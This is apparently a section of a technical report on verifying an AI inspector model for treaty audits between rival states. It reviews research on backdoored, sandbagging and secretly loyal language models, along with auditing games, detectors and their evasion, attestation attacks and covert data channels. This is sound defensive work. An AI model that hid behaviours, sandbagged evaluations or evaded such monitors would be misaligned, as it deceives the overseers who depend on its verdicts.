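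3. **White-box, small random networks.** The same holds for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, if it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few dimensions of very noisy data (the Sparse PCA problem).

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to any neural network whose supplier *obfuscates* it before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can make sense of its code. The proof assumes that a very strong kind of obfuscation is possible and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The version for language models also needs a method of hiding messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Two states can avoid the problem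 by refusing any obfuscated model.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (July 2026) proved a stronger theorem in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. For one class of deep networks, no test can reliably recognise the backdoor, however much computing power the examiner has. A test can beat guessing only by a small margin, which shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. If that layer reduces 10,000 numbers to one, the margin is around 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors. Anyone with the backdoor's key can turn any input into a different one that the network treats as nearly identical. Assuming certain lattice problems are hard to solve, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair of inputs.

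The theorem requires that the first layer consist of fixed random numbers, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. Today's large language models are not built this way. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 result on random Fourier features: someone without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively than the key holder.

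### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems shows that any real language model contains a backdoor. But the black-box result means that questioning a model can't prove that it has no backdoor, so the states should reject any model whose weights they can't examine. The white-box results are less discouraging. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which tries to extend them to pre-trained image classifiers, explains that the 2022 proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution. The weights of a pre-trained model don't follow one. Examining a language model's weights may therefore reveal a backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to.

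Knowing how a model was trained also still helps. In the 2022 white-box results, the cheater follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This kind of cheating fails if the two states generate those numbers together, as they could in joint training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that verified training costs much more than ordinary training and is hard to apply when the supplier also contributes the expertise.

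Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. The same paper proves that the signature-based backdoors can survive it, and Hubinger and colleagues found in experiments that backdoors in language models can survive safety training. Two states that take a published base model and do the post-training together may therefore remove much of its national bias but leave an old backdoor in place.

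Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that anyone with enough labelled examples can reconstruct a backdoor that entered a model only through the labels on its training examples. If an attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers, anyone else with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too complicated to learn, the attacker's training fails as well. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

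But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an inspecting party may not have any. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or manipulate the random numbers used in training.

### Defences that come with a proof

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to remove backdoors without first looking for them. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers in clock arithmetic, where they wrap around at a fixed limit, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and for *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two answers. The *u* cancels out. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to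 about 1%. Someone who had sabotaged the sum *x* + *y* would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks for it.

The method works because the answer to one sum can be worked out from the answers to other sums. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These defences don't require access to the weights. But nobody knows how to work out the answer to "Is this part of a covert influence campaign?" from answers about other, randomly chosen records. The states could have a second model paraphrase each record before the inspector reads it. That would probably remove a trigger made of exact words, but not one that depends on the subject, and it might also make the evidence less clear.

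Another approach is to detect the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks a yes-or-no function, and a randomly chosen input then becomes the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that it answers wrongly on the trigger but changes at most a fraction *ε* of all answers. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

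The outcome depends on how flexible this type of function is, as measured by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which such functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no. A defender with unlimited computing power loses with a probability roughly proportional to the VC dimension times *ε*. With a dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the product is 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins.

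With realistic computing power, the defender can still win if a program can efficiently learn functions of that type. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, under assumptions like those of Kalavasis and colleagues. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the negative result is probably the relevant one for an inspector model. The game is also easier for the defender than real life, because the trigger is chosen at random. A state would choose its own trigger, and no general defence of this kind is possible in that case.

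### Blind audits of language models

With no proof to rely on, the states would have to look for backdoors by experiment. In a blind audit, one team hides something in a model and another tries to find it.

The largest test so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and has been trained not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the tested model to continue. Tools that read the tested model's internal activity helped less.

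Success also depended on how the behaviour got into the model. For models that had learned it from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better. In an earlier game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a model without one.

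The test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests (*sandbagging*) unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than they would get on average by tossing a coin.

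Removing the sandbagging was easier. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it didn't show which models had been sandbagging. Such training would help if a state had taught the inspector to overlook violations it could recognise. But the auditors would need an example from the kind of case the model was mishandling, because training on other tasks did not work.

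The closest match to a state's backdoor is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician, but only when a user held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and almost never in others. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques detected nothing unless they knew who the beneficiary was, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour.

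Once the auditors knew the beneficiary, 21 of 450 replies from the three models revealed the loyalty. That is under 5%, but an auditor who can ask thousands of questions needs only a few revealing replies. Treaty auditors would also start with a good guess about the beneficiary. For three other models, whose makers had diluted the harmful examples with ordinary conversations, only 2 of 450 replies were revealing.

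Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying random training examples looked. It picked out harmful ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. Real poisoning could be much sparser. In work by Souly and colleagues, which the paper cites, around 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If 250 documents were hidden among 10 million, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of including one, so the states would need a model to read all the data.

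### Automatic detectors

Detectors have done much better than auditors in some tests. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme that tested backdoor detectors on models the detectors' developers had never seen. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the scores as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the round on language models, detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.00.

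Every trigger in that round worked at least 95% of the time. When the evaluators tested the same four detectors on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to chance. A state might well accept a less reliable trigger, because it could put the trigger in many records. Reese and colleagues also found that clean models sometimes pick up accidental weaknesses that look like backdoors. The states should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to reject the model, but not as proof that someone cheated.

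Newer detectors try to find backdoors whose triggers nobody can guess. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger or its effect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner extracts memorised training examples from the model and searches them for recurring phrases. It recovered a working trigger from most of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It may miss triggers that depend on context.

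*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a detector that compares a model's reactions to prompts on different subjects. The group of prompts containing the trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models. Prompts similar to the trigger also stood out. For example, when the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, the detector also reacted to calmer mentions of Harry Potter and to obsession with other fictional series. An examiner may therefore need to guess only the trigger's general subject.

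The search is much harder without the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's answers back to it as new prompts. This set off a backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, while repeating the same prompt did so in 1 of 120. The method found nothing in one of the six models.

Other detectors run while the model is processing inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes one that separated backdoor-triggering inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even when the trigger depended on context. Two detectors based on patterns of internal activity did little better than chance on that trigger. During inspections, a detector like the first could send suspicious records to a second model.

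### How far this helps against a state

A state can download every published detector and keep adjusting its model until none of them flags it. Most of the backdoors in these studies were not adjusted to evade detectors in this way. The British game came closer, because one team was trying to fool the other, and the auditors did worst there. Most of the models were also much smaller than today's best open-weight models. A detector's perfect score on researchers' backdoors is therefore little evidence that it would catch a state's.

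The states' examiners would have some advantages too. They could take months, read the weights, demand training records and reject a model on suspicion alone. Rejecting a model is usually wiser than trying to repair it, since Reese and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure it is gone.

Tampering after certification is easiest to detect, because the weights would no longer match the hash on the certificate. Tampering during an agreed update is harder to detect, because the weights are supposed to change. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for this case, which compares the weight changes in a suspect model with those in clean models. It flagged every backdoor in its tests, but it also flagged two of six clean models that had learned at a different speed. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both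 false alarms. The states should therefore fix the training settings for each update and produce some clean updates with the same settings for comparison.

| Suspicion | Safeguard | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier secretly works for the inspected state | Use a panel of models from separate suppliers, or let the inspecting state supply the model and limit its output | Panel members may share a compromised source, and the inspecting state's model may raise false alarms |
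| The supplier rigged the training | Generate the random numbers jointly and check the training records | The agreed data or method may itself contain a backdoor |
| Someone poisoned the training data | Have each state screen every example with its own model | Some harmful examples look innocent, and the data behind a published base model may be secret |
| Someone altered the model after certification | Check the hash of the weights before every inspection | Compromised hardware may report a false hash |
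| An agreed update contains a backdoor | Compare it with clean updates and certify the model again | The attacker may have designed the backdoor to pass known detectors |

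## Choosing the hardware that runs the inspector

The two states can trust a certified model only if they can trust the computer it runs on. A rigged machine could report the right hash and then run different software, or copy the records while the model reads them. The states can rely on a chip with built-in protection, have several computers check each other, or ask for a mathematical proof of each verdict.

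### How attestation works

AMD, Intel and Nvidia all sell processors with trusted execution environments, and cloud companies rent them out. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version, which isolates a whole virtual machine from the software that manages the server.

1. The host starts the inspector in an isolated environment. The chip encrypts the environment's memory with a key that the rest of the server never receives, and it detects attempts to alter the contents.
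2. A small security processor on the same chip *measures* the code, which means that it computes a hash of the software loaded at the start.
3. The inspector creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the environment.
4. The inspected party sends a random number. The security processor then signs a report with a key derived from fuses that the maker set in the factory:

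   report = Sign(hash of the code, random number, inspector's public key)

5. The inspected party checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, that the hash matches the one in the inspection plan, and that the random number is the one it has just sent.
6. If everything matches, the inspected party encrypts the key to its records with the inspector's public key. Only the isolated inspector can recover that key and read the records.

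The inspecting party makes the same checks with its own random number before it accepts a verdict. Both sides should build the software from its source code and compute the expected hash themselves, so that neither has to trust the other.

The first measurement may leave out the model, because operators often load its parameters later. In Duddu and He's system, the isolated software therefore hashes the parameters too. This took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At that speed, hashing 3 trillion parameters would take about six hours, unless several processors hashed them in parallel. The system then signs a statement linking the model, the prompt, the input and the output. Duddu and He found that these signatures added less than 0.2% to the running time.

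A valid attestation proves that particular code started on a genuine chip on this occasion, or "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it. If both states approve software with a hidden backdoor, the chip will still issue a valid report for it. Attestation also can't show that the records are true, so a state could encrypt a month of invented requests and receive a signed "pass". And it doesn't stop the host from switching the machine off during an inspection.

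### What protection costs

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used these steps to test a model while keeping its parameters secret and hiding the questions from its developer, who could otherwise train the model on them. The developer and the auditor each load encrypted material into a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and releases one overall result. A public log stores the signed result with the model's hash, so later users can check that they are talking to the version that was tested.

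Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype, which used Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs language models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave's protection roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by another 22. To save memory, they also compressed the model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU.

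GPUs with built-in protection have removed most of this penalty. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of only 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 with well-configured software. The loss was 30–40% with standard settings, so an operator who knows the system can get much better performance. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable throughput gap, though the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

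Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that a protected job could not run across several GPUs, which would have ruled out the biggest open-weight models. The B200 system encrypts traffic between GPUs, so this limit is disappearing too. Cost and speed are no longer good reasons for the two states to reject trusted chips.

### Why rivals may still refuse a trusted chip

Anyone who relies on an attestation must trust the chip's maker. Asad and colleagues list what AMD's customers must believe, including that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe, and that the security processor's software has no exploitable flaws. The last belief was wrong for the first generation of these chips. Researchers combined several flaws to extract the secret behind the signing key, which let them forge attestations.

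Outsiders can check little of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) is an attempt to reconstruct how Nvidia's protection works, but only one component had open source code, and the paper's descriptions of some others are partly guesses. Nvidia also runs an attestation service for its own chips and supplies the reference values used to check them. To inspect the United States, China would have to trust an American company's design, keys and attestation service.

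Physical attacks are a problem even if the maker is honest. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone attaches a small device to a server's memory and extracts secrets from the protected environment. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reported that it defeats the latest protections from all three chip makers. The device costs less than $1,000 to build, according to SecurityWeek, and the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

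Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its product is not meant to protect against such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about AMD's product and adds that the company plans no fix. This is reasonable for the usual customer, a business that rents computers from a cloud company and trusts that company's staff not to tamper with the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix requires changes to the processor, and that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install the device on the machine.

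In an inspection, however, the guards may work for one of the parties. The value of a successful attack depends on who hosts the machine.

| Host | What the host could gain by breaking the chip |
|---|---|
| Inspected party | A forged "pass", or a copy of a secret inspector model |
| Inspecting party | The private records |
| Outsider | Any of these, to pass on to one of the parties |

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a weakness that an attacker with administrative control of the server could use to interfere with protected software, without physical access. AMD has issued fixes for its main server chips, and the attestation shows whether a chip has the fix, so the parties can refuse to use a machine without it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a flaw in the security processor that does require physical access, which AMD fixed as an extra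 precaution.

Secrets can also leak through a *side channel*, a physical effect of a computation such as its timing or power use. Researchers reported that they could extract parts of encryption keys by monitoring power use, and AMD replied that this was another way to exploit weaknesses it already knew about. Asad and colleagues say that AMD has made such attacks harder but has not eliminated them.

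The parties could make a false verdict less likely by running the same inspection on chips from several makers and comparing the results. This would also make a leak more likely because, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, every machine receives the secret data, and one broken chip is enough to leak it.

### How language models react to an attestation

If the inspected party used an AI agent to hand over its records, the agent would need to know whether the inspector's computer was safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how well language models handle this. Ten models each played an inventor's agent answering questions from a possible investor. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

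| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a trusted execution environment | 0.30 |
| It was in one, according to the prompt alone | 0.45 |
| It was in one, and the attestation was valid | 0.47 |
| It was supposedly in one, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the unsupported claim. After a valid attestation, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53.

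The attestations were simulated, and the models were negotiating a sale, which is quite different from an inspection. But it is worrying that an unsupported sentence in the prompt raised disclosure by about half, while adding valid evidence made little difference on average. An inspected party should leave the decision to ordinary software that withholds the key until every check in step 5 succeeds, so that the agent has nothing to judge.

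### Three computers that must agree

Cankaya thinks rival states should stop looking for a chip that both can trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Sabotage can be almost invisible. In one demonstration, researchers planted a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding parts or altering the chip's layout.

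In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own computer. The inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party each supply one. The three computers use different parts and software, and are kept under constant watch in sealed enclosures inside the inspected state's data centre.

1. The inspecting state sends in its choice of commitments over a one-way link.
2. The inspected state supplies the matching records. Optical splitters, which are glass fibres fused together so that light divides between them, deliver the same input to all three computers.
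3. Each computer checks the records against the commitments and runs the inspector.
4. Equipment compares the three outputs. If they match, the verdict leaves and both states receive it. If they differ, no verdict leaves and an investigation begins.

The inspecting state can believe the verdict because its own computer produced the same one. The inspected state can let a rival's computer read its secrets because that computer can release only what the other two have also produced. Requiring all three to match prevents a single broken machine from sending out the data, which could happen if the inspection simply ran on several makers' chips.

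The one-way links, known as *data diodes*, are simple enough for both sides to examine. Each has a laser at one end and a light sensor at the other, with no laser for sending anything back. The inspected state can add splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way. If the states suspect a component, they can remove it and send it to a laboratory.

The outgoing link needs more care, because the inspecting state's computer could hide a message in the brightness or timing of its light pulses. The inspected state's equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and resends it as new light pulses, at random times or in batches. A splitter returns a copy to the inspecting state's computer, which checks that nobody changed the verdict on the way.

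This still leaves a small leak. The inspecting state's computer can give a wrong answer on purpose, which stops the verdict from leaving, and the missing verdict is a signal. Cankaya counts each fault as one bit and suggests that the states agree on how many faults to tolerate. As with false alarms, the week of each fault also carries information. A year of weekly audits with up to two faults allows 1 + 52 + 1,326 = 1,379 patterns, or 10.4 bits.

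The inspected state can also abuse the rule that all three computers must agree. If it has cheated, it can set its computer to output "pass" whatever the records show, which turns a proven violation into an unexplained disagreement. The third party's computer would help investigators, since its output shows which state's machine disagreed with the other two. Cankaya leaves the investigation procedure open, and the states would need to settle it before the first audit.

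Computers that have not been tampered with can also reach different verdicts, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. These differences can change a word in a model's reasoning and then its verdict. To prevent this, all three machines must produce exactly the same arithmetic results. Cankaya has written software that does this for Qwen3 4B, a small model, but has not optimised it for speed. A system called Verde gets identical results on several kinds of Nvidia GPU, which is easier than matching chips from three independent suppliers.

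Another difficulty is that a computer simple enough for its owner to trust fully is too slow to run a large model. Cankaya would let it send the heavy computation to a fast, untrusted chip and check the result. When the task is to confirm that a listed model wrote a certain answer, the trusted computer sends the chip the request but not the answer, so a rigged chip can't just repeat it. This precaution helps much less with the inspector's own verdict, because a rigged chip that always returns "pass" will usually be right.

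Nobody has built the complete system. Aircraft and railways have long used several computers that compare results, but mainly to catch accidental faults, not sabotage by a rival state.

### Proofs in place of trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the rival's computer in the data centre. The inspected state would run the inspector on its own machines and send out the verdict with a proof that the agreed model produced it from the committed records. Cankaya treats this as a backup plan until the proofs take less computation.

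The system zkLLM, the usual reference point, took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens. That is already fast enough to check which models a data centre runs. Cankaya calculates that 100 such GPUs could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all requests had broken the rule.

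This option is too slow for finding rare influence campaigns, because processing a weekly sample of 5 million records, each 2,048 tokens long, would take about 6,600 A100s running all week.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by proving time per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The last column below shows the proving time each rate implies for the 13-billion-parameter, 2,048-token task.

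| System | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Time for the same task | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 0.48–0.75 | 13–20 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | 15 seconds | Yes |

Some of the gain comes from better hardware, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as an A100. An inspection would also require hiding the secret data, which Sable doesn't do yet. FlashProve does hide it, and its developers measured it on a much larger model, though with only 1,024 tokens of context. At 15 seconds per record, FlashProve could handle the 5 million records each week with about 120 H100s, in a data centre with 200,000 AI chips.

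A real inspection would need more computation, because the model must also read each customer's other requests. If that took 100,000 tokens per record, the number of GPUs would rise to at least 6,000, though a quick first screen could reduce it. The inspector would also probably have more than 13 billion parameters. Cankaya extrapolates from zkLLM that a model 100 times larger would take only ten times as long per proof, but if proof time grew in proportion to model size, it would take 100 times as long.

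Ordinary processors are far too slow for this work. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a time of about 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, with 32 processor threads. Proving that a model came from an agreed training run is also slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, excluding the time needed to commit to the model's parameters.

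A faster method gives up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needs 388.3 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and describes a check that takes milliseconds. Whoever runs the model commits to all its internal values, then reveals those along a path through the network, together with some of the parameters. An open-weight inspector's parameters are already public, but its internal values depend on the records and might reveal part of their content.

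Most proof systems use whole numbers, while language models normally use fractions, so the states would have to certify a version of the inspector converted to whole numbers. The conversion seems to do little harm. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, Cankaya cites a rise from only 6.520 to 6.528 in a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Like an attestation, a proof can't expose a backdoored model or invented records.

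### Which host suits which parties

Two friendly companies can use trusted chips in a commercial cloud that neither runs. The protection costs little, and neither company is likely to bribe a cloud provider's staff to tamper with a server. They should insist on the latest security fixes and keep their most valuable secrets out of the records.

A regulator can use the same chips but should be stricter about where they are kept. A company that hosts its own inspector has the opportunity and a motive to forge a "pass". The regulator could put the machine in an independent data centre, or seal it at the company's site and send staff to check the seals without warning. The regulator's power to fine a company for tampering makes up for some of the hardware's weaknesses.

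The two rival states can't buy a suitable host today. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling how AI models are used. Fifteen already use commercial technology, but the paper judges none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The states' best option is to build Cankaya's three-computer system and let each side's experts attack it before any secret records go in. They could also start using zero-knowledge proofs to check which models ran, and extend them to the inspector's verdicts as the proofs take less computation.

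## Making sure the inspector sees genuine and complete records

Suppose the inspector model never makes a mistake and runs on computers that neither state can tamper with. The inspected state's data centre answers 17 billion requests in one day, and 17 million of the answers break the rules. If that state chooses which records the inspector reads, it will leave out those 17 million. It could also hand over every record but replace the banned answers with harmless text. Either way, the inspector correctly finds no violations in the records it receives and returns "pass".

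The inspecting state therefore needs answers to three questions, which Baker separates in a similar way:

- Is each record genuine, meaning that it shows what the data centre really did?
- Is the set complete, meaning that the records account for all the data centre's work?
- Does the other state have a data centre that it never declared?

### Fingerprinting traffic as it happens

In Cankaya's design, the hashes are computed by *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Each tap sits on the link that every request and answer must cross between a group of AI servers and the outside world.

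1. The inspecting state's tap computes a hash of each small batch of traffic. It uses fixed circuits without software and doesn't interpret the content.
2. Both states receive the hashes and note when they arrive. The tap sends no times of its own, because a rigged tap could hide a message in the last digits.
3. The inspected state computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
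4. The inspected state keeps the readable traffic and writes a *manifest*, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.

The inspecting state picks its random sample only after the inspected state can no longer change its records. If a sampled record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the inspected state fails the audit. Without this rule, it could withhold incriminating records and claim they were lost.

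The audit needs a manifest because the tap doesn't detect where a request begins or ends. Hashes picked at random would mostly come from pieces of large files and rarely from a short political post. With a manifest, the inspecting state can pick whole requests. But the inspected state writes the manifest and might label banned answers as file downloads, so the audit should also sample items not labeled as answers. The computers in the sealed room can check whether the labels are correct.

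Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps. Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic in Frankfurt. But Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does the hashing in simple circuits at full network speed, and experts have yet to attack the whole arrangement as a hostile state would.

A state might also try to send data around the tap, for instance by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. That limit would make smuggling out a large model very slow, but it would not stop an influence campaign. One kilobit per second adds up to 10.8 megabytes a day, enough for 10,000 posts of 1,000 characters each.

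### Accounting for all the chips

Genuine records can still leave out part of the work. The inspector can look for gaps by comparing the recorded work with the work the chips could have done. Power meters can give a rough estimate of how busy the chips were. If the estimate is 20 hours of heavy computing and the records cover only 15, the inspected state has to account for the other five.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material, such as uranium and plutonium, to weapons. According to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), each facility must submit an itemised list of its nuclear material, which the agency compares with its own measurements. Krawec suggests an equivalent list of the hardware in a data centre, but thinks this would require an international body with the power to demand one.

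Such accounting is better at finding large gaps than small ones. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, a 1% error in the power estimate could hide the work of 2,000 chips.

Cankaya also suggests testing whether a machine has room for a hidden model. The inspecting state fills the machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that had secretly kept something else in memory would have to fetch some pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer. Reading from local memory takes around a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching from another server takes one or two microseconds. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can measure such small differences reliably enough to tell which server's memory the data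 came from.

### Re-running a request

A hash from the tap shows that a text left the servers, but not which model wrote it. An operator could use a banned model and name a permitted one in the records. To catch this, the auditors can give the permitted model the same request and compare the results.

A computer can give different outputs for the same input even when nobody has tampered with it, which makes its records harder to check. Rounding differences can arise even on a single chip, because the order of addition can change with the number of other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

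DiFR allows for these small differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total. The operator and the checker use the same *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its noise, so the noise is identical for both. The checker then computes the following for each token in the record:

*z*(token) = model's score + temperature × noise

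*d* = *z*(checker's choice) − *z*(recorded token)

The temperature setting controls how random the answers are. The value of *d* is zero if both sides chose the same token, small if rounding changed a close choice, and often large if another model wrote the text. The checker averages *d* over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest operators.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. After 300 tokens, about 200 words, the method could distinguish a full model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. This is encouraging, because a compressed copy behaves much like the original, and a different model should be easier to spot. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the checker can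 process all the tokens at once.

A second version of the method compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal activity and needed only 2 tokens to detect the compressed copy. But it can't replace the first version, because an operator could write propaganda with a banned model, run the finished text through the permitted one, and record snapshots that match perfectly.

The smallest changes were harder to detect. When the checker had to accept honest results from different types of chip, the standard score could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in the largest of the three models. It could when both sides used the same hardware and software.

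Tolerating mismatches also lets a cheating operator hide data. Where honest operators' computers produce different tokens, there are usually two or three plausible ones, so a cheat could hide roughly one bit by choosing between them. If 2% of tokens offer such a choice, a 300-token answer could hide about 6 bits, and 17 billion answers a day could hide about 13 gigabytes.

Cankaya would prefer exact replay, which removes this freedom. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact model and software, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together at each step. Only the last item changes during normal operation, so the extra record-keeping is small. The two states could start with DiFR, which works with existing software, and move to exact replay once it is fast enough.

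### How many records to check

The auditors can't re-run and read every request, so they depend on random samples. The sampling formula for the weekly audits has a short derivation. Suppose a share *p* of the records breaks the rules. A randomly chosen record is then compliant with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditors choose *n* records independently, the chance that all of them are compliant is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

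*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance rises quickly with the size of the sample:

| Records checked | Chance of a violation in the sample if 1% break the rules | If 0.1% break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% |

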